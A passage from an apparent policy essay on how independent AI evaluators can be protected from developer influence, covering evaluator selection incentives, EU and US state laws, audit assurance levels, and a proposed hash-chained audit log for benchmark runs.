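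SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a related argument in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), before METR's terms were public. Gyges wrote that Anthropic could revoke at will any authority METR had over it, and that METR was too small and too close socially to the people it assesses. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw from the work if it were bound by the rules for accountants.

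The terms announced in October addressed only part of this problem. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, but a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment that it made on its own. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors are effective in large part because a bank can't remove them over a report it dislikes.

Adan and colleagues usefully separate authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. An evaluator has full authority over infrastructure only if the provider cannot withdraw the resources at will. They therefore treat a philanthropic grant as belonging to the evaluator for the period it covers, but credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control.

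They applied this framework to twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and to three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped with the analysis. Its staff co-authored the report, but the documents do not show that the institute ran any models. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing. Across the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the infrastructure never had more than partial independence.

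That finding is partly true by definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to continue without a provider's approval as a component of independence. The sample is also small and includes only projects with enough public documentation to study. The framework is more useful for examining whether evaluators in other arrangements can choose their targets without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep testing as new models appear, and run hostile tests without risking their access.

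METR's arrangement with Anthropic does reasonably well on publication, apart from the redactions, and poorly on continuity. A benchmark maker with an ordinary API account is in some ways better placed, because it needs no invitation, can publish whatever it likes, and can open another account if the developer closes the first. It loses much of this freedom when it asks for early access to an unreleased model, a higher rate limit or an exemption from data retention.

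### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Credit rating agencies depend on the companies they rate in a similar way. A company that issues bonds usually chooses and pays the agency that rates them, and can go to another agency if it expects a better rating there. Many critics blame this arrangement for some of the inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike these agencies, METR takes no payment, but a developer that controls access can still choose among evaluators.

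Such a choice can reduce criticism even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer starts with 20 evaluators. Ten are strict and publish serious criticism in 40 per cent of their reports, while the other ten are more lenient and do so in 10 per cent. After a critical report, the developer ends the evaluator's access half the time. It renews everyone else's. If $c$ is a group's rate of criticism, the expected number left in that group after $t$ rounds is

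$$10\left(1 - \frac{c}{2}\right)^t.$$

After five rounds, about 3.3 strict evaluators and 7.7 lenient ones remain. The share of reports with serious criticism falls from 25 to 19 per cent, although no evaluator has softened a finding or changed their mind.

The numbers are invented, so the calculation shows only that selection can have this effect. A more elaborate simulation would have the same limitation unless it used data on how often developers drop evaluators after criticism. Collecting that data would require a record of which arrangements ended and why. METR's pilot with four developers allowed participants to leave silently, and a term like that makes such a record impossible. Evaluators could help create one with little effort by insisting on the right to announce when a developer ends or declines an evaluation.

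Two proposals would change who pays evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that companies now select the outside evaluators whose work supports their safety claims. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators instead. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, because donations are unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluations.

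With a common fund, a developer could not punish a critic simply by cancelling a contract. But under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the developers, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Developers as a group would then have some influence over which evaluators received funding, unless somebody else made those decisions. A clearinghouse would be a better choice to make them, especially if it also assigned an evaluator to each developer, which would prevent developers from looking for the most lenient one. Neither kind of funding would oblige a developer to give the evaluator access.

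## Laws, audits and logs

Developers can deny access to most outside evaluators, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access and fine a developer that refuses. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws that mention outside testing. All these rules are meant to address dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they offer little to an organisation that ranks models on mathematics or coding.

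### Access on the Commission's orders

The EU's AI Act gives this power to the Commission's AI Office. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has collected is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that a developer also faces fines for incomplete or misleading answers to the Office's questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

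The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for more than API access, including the model's weights, the machines that host it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, and the developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. This ban presumably covers the rate limits and refusals that distort ordinary benchmark runs.

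The Commission may also order the developer to disable logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. No other evaluator has a comparable legal right to keep its questions out of a developer's records. With employee-level access, the Commission could check whether the logging had stopped.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, as well as contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is longer than the period covered by AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment, but much shorter than the 48 months PNAS asks about. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because many people who know how to test these models have worked with their developers.

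A benchmark maker cannot use these powers. The Commission could find out whether the model that passed a safety test was the one on sale, but it would need a reason connected with compliance or systemic risk, and a suspicious leaderboard ranking would not normally be enough.

### The Code of Practice and evaluators' prompts

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers outside evaluators in more detail. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) Signing it is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

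Signatories must have independent evaluators test a model as part of their risk assessment, unless it is no riskier than an earlier model or they can't find anyone qualified. Appendix 3.5 forbids signatories from "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" unless the evaluators expressly permit it. This is stricter than a promise not to train on the questions, because a signatory would also need permission to keep the prompts for 30 days to check for abuse. But the appendix doesn't stop a developer from asking for permission during negotiations over access, when an evaluator may find it hard to say no.

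The rules are looser once the model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, signatories may store and analyse evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. They may not train on the inputs or outputs without permission. They must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication for more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases.

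Closing a critic's account would presumably count as technical retaliation. Choosing a different evaluator next time would be harder to challenge, because each signatory sets its own selection criteria, though it must publish them.

These protections probably do not cover most rankings. The Code defines a model evaluation as a technique for assessing systemic risk, and an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A non-profit that a signatory allows to run a private hacking test should qualify. Epoch AI would have a much weaker claim to protection when it runs FrontierMath through an ordinary account, and so would Arena, which also sells evaluations to developers. The Code mentions public leaderboards only as one example of how a developer might monitor its model after release.

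Signatories also have to send the AI Office a report describing the versions of the model they sell and how those versions differ. The Office could learn of a discrepancy like the one between the two versions of o3, though the public sees at most a summary. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a private test, this could disclose some of the questions, so an evaluator should settle in advance who will choose the samples and who will see them.

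### California, New York and Illinois

The main duties in all three state laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess those risks, and a report on each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved.

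| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Access for benchmark makers | No | No | No |
| Limits on keeping test questions | No | No | No |

A company could satisfy the reporting rule by stating that no outside evaluator took part. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so publishing a misleading score on a test of bioweapons knowledge might break them, but publishing a misleading mathematics score would not. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves other legal duties in place, which could include general rules against misleading advertising. Only state authorities can enforce the act, so an evaluator could not sue under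 it.

The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also shows how little these laws concern rankings. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, but giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A company could probably test 27 variants on Arena, then, without reporting any of them. The exemption makes sense for safety testing, because developers might arrange fewer outside tests if they had to publish a report before each one.

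California and New York both considered stricter rules than they enacted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes an earlier version with annual third-party audits from 2030, which the enacted law omits. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's bill first required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. The amended act dropped this requirement, which would have helped anyone checking a developer's published safety scores. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027.

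Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first US state to require annual audits. From 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin, developers must file disclosure statements and protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

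Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. The audit covers only the developer's compliance with the safety rules. An auditor might look at routing records if the developer's framework made promises about outside testing, but the law doesn't require auditors to check whether a benchmark maker got the same model as customers.

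### Levels of access and assurance

The EU's Code requires "adequate" access for evaluators, a term that is open to dispute. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, low-risk models |
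| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability |

An evaluator with an ordinary API account has AL1 access at best. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues also recommend stable access to the tested version after newer ones appear, so that others can repeat a test.

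Deeper access would make a test more accurate, but it would not necessarily show that customers get the model that was tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest providing some white-box tools through an API, without giving the evaluator the weights. The developer would still decide which weights the API runs.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice, proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. METR's work inside Anthropic has since had some features of AAL-2, such as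 staff interviews and access to internal data.

An auditor would need something close to AAL-4 to establish that a developer had not secretly substituted a model. A less demanding audit could still find accidental differences and open policies that nobody had told the evaluator about, and these have caused most of the documented problems.

An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. They propose continuous monitoring of API behaviour and configuration to detect this. Under this rule, Claude Fable 5's June scores would have lapsed as soon as Anthropic changed the cybersecurity classifier.

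### A log of one benchmark run

Suppose the evaluator with 300 mathematics questions asks each one four times. A useful audit log would contain an entry for each of the 1,200 requests, with the time, the request ID and enough detail to reconstruct how the server handled it.

| Recorded item | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | A different model from the one on sale |
| Hash of the configuration, including system prompt, numerical precision and effort setting | A quantized copy, or extra computation for the evaluator |
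| Routing decision and the rule behind it | Special treatment of the evaluator's account |
| Classifier result, fallback model and any other intervention | Answers from another model, or deliberately weakened answers |
| Each time a person or program opens the prompt | Staff reading the questions, or a training team copying them |

Parts of this already exist, such as Anthropic's records of Fable 5's fallbacks and of staff access to retained conversations. The audit trails that Charnock and colleagues recommend instead record what evaluators do on a developer's systems, to protect the developer's secrets. A signed log that also identifies the weights and the routing is still only a proposal.

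The developer's servers would have to write the log, since only they can observe these steps. To make later changes detectable, each entry can include a hash of everything before it. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ is a hash function, the server computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

starting from an agreed value $h_0$. Changing entry 40 changes $h_{40}$ and every later hash, including the last one, $h_{1200}$.

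The chain alone is weak protection, because a developer that holds the whole log can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. The server should sign the last hash with the developer's private key and send it to the evaluator and an outside custodian as soon as the run ends. If the developer later produces an altered log, its last hash will not match the signed one. The custodian could be an audit firm, a regulator or a public log, and would need only the signed hashes. By comparing their copies, the evaluator and the custodian can also catch a developer that keeps two versions of the log.

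A dishonest developer could still sign a false or incomplete log. It could record the hash of one model while running another, or read the prompts through a system that records nothing. Attestation from secure hardware could provide evidence for the entries about weights and software. To check the rest, an auditor would have to inspect the program that writes the log and compare a sample of entries with other server records.

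If a fraction $f$ of the entries is false and the auditor can recognise a false entry on inspection, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of $m$ is

$$1 - (1-f)^m.$$

If 5 per cent of the entries were false, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include a false one. At 0.03 per cent, the rate Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's silent safeguard, an auditor would need to check about 10,000 entries for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. That is a lot of work, but far less than it would have taken to detect the safeguard with a general benchmark.

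### Cost, secrecy and stored questions

Computing power is a minor part of the cost. At four bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 gigabytes. A machine that hashes two gigabytes a second could hash them in less than seven minutes, and would have to do so only when it loads the model. Staff time costs more. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outside access could strain developers' teams, and suggest common standards and a single liaison to reduce the work. The cost seems easier to justify for a company with more than $500 million in revenue than for a start-up.

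Trade secrets are a stronger objection. A full log would show how often the developer updates a model, how many models share one name and which prompts trigger the safeguards, even though a hash doesn't reveal the weights. Competitors and attackers would find that information useful. The evaluator could receive only the entries for its own account, while an auditor examined the rest at the developer's offices. Illinois already lets developers require on-site review and restrict copying and note-taking. If the restrictions are too tight, though, the auditor may be unable to check the log properly.

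An auditor must look at other customers' accounts to tell whether an evaluator got special treatment, which raises a privacy concern. The auditor doesn't need the text of anyone's prompts, however. Totals for each group would show whether, for example, every request from the evaluator went to one set of weights while a tenth of comparable customer requests went to another. The developer could delete the individual entries after a fixed period and keep the totals and signed hashes, but nobody could then recheck the entries.

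A log that contained the test questions would recreate the privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe, so it should contain a hash of each question instead. With an ordinary hash, someone who guessed a question could confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing the two. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each question before hashing it, and sending the developer only the result for the log. The evaluator can still prove later that an entry refers to its question.

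The developer's server must still read the question to answer it, and could save a copy that never appears in the log. If an investigator later found such a copy, the signed log would at least show that the developer's records were incomplete.
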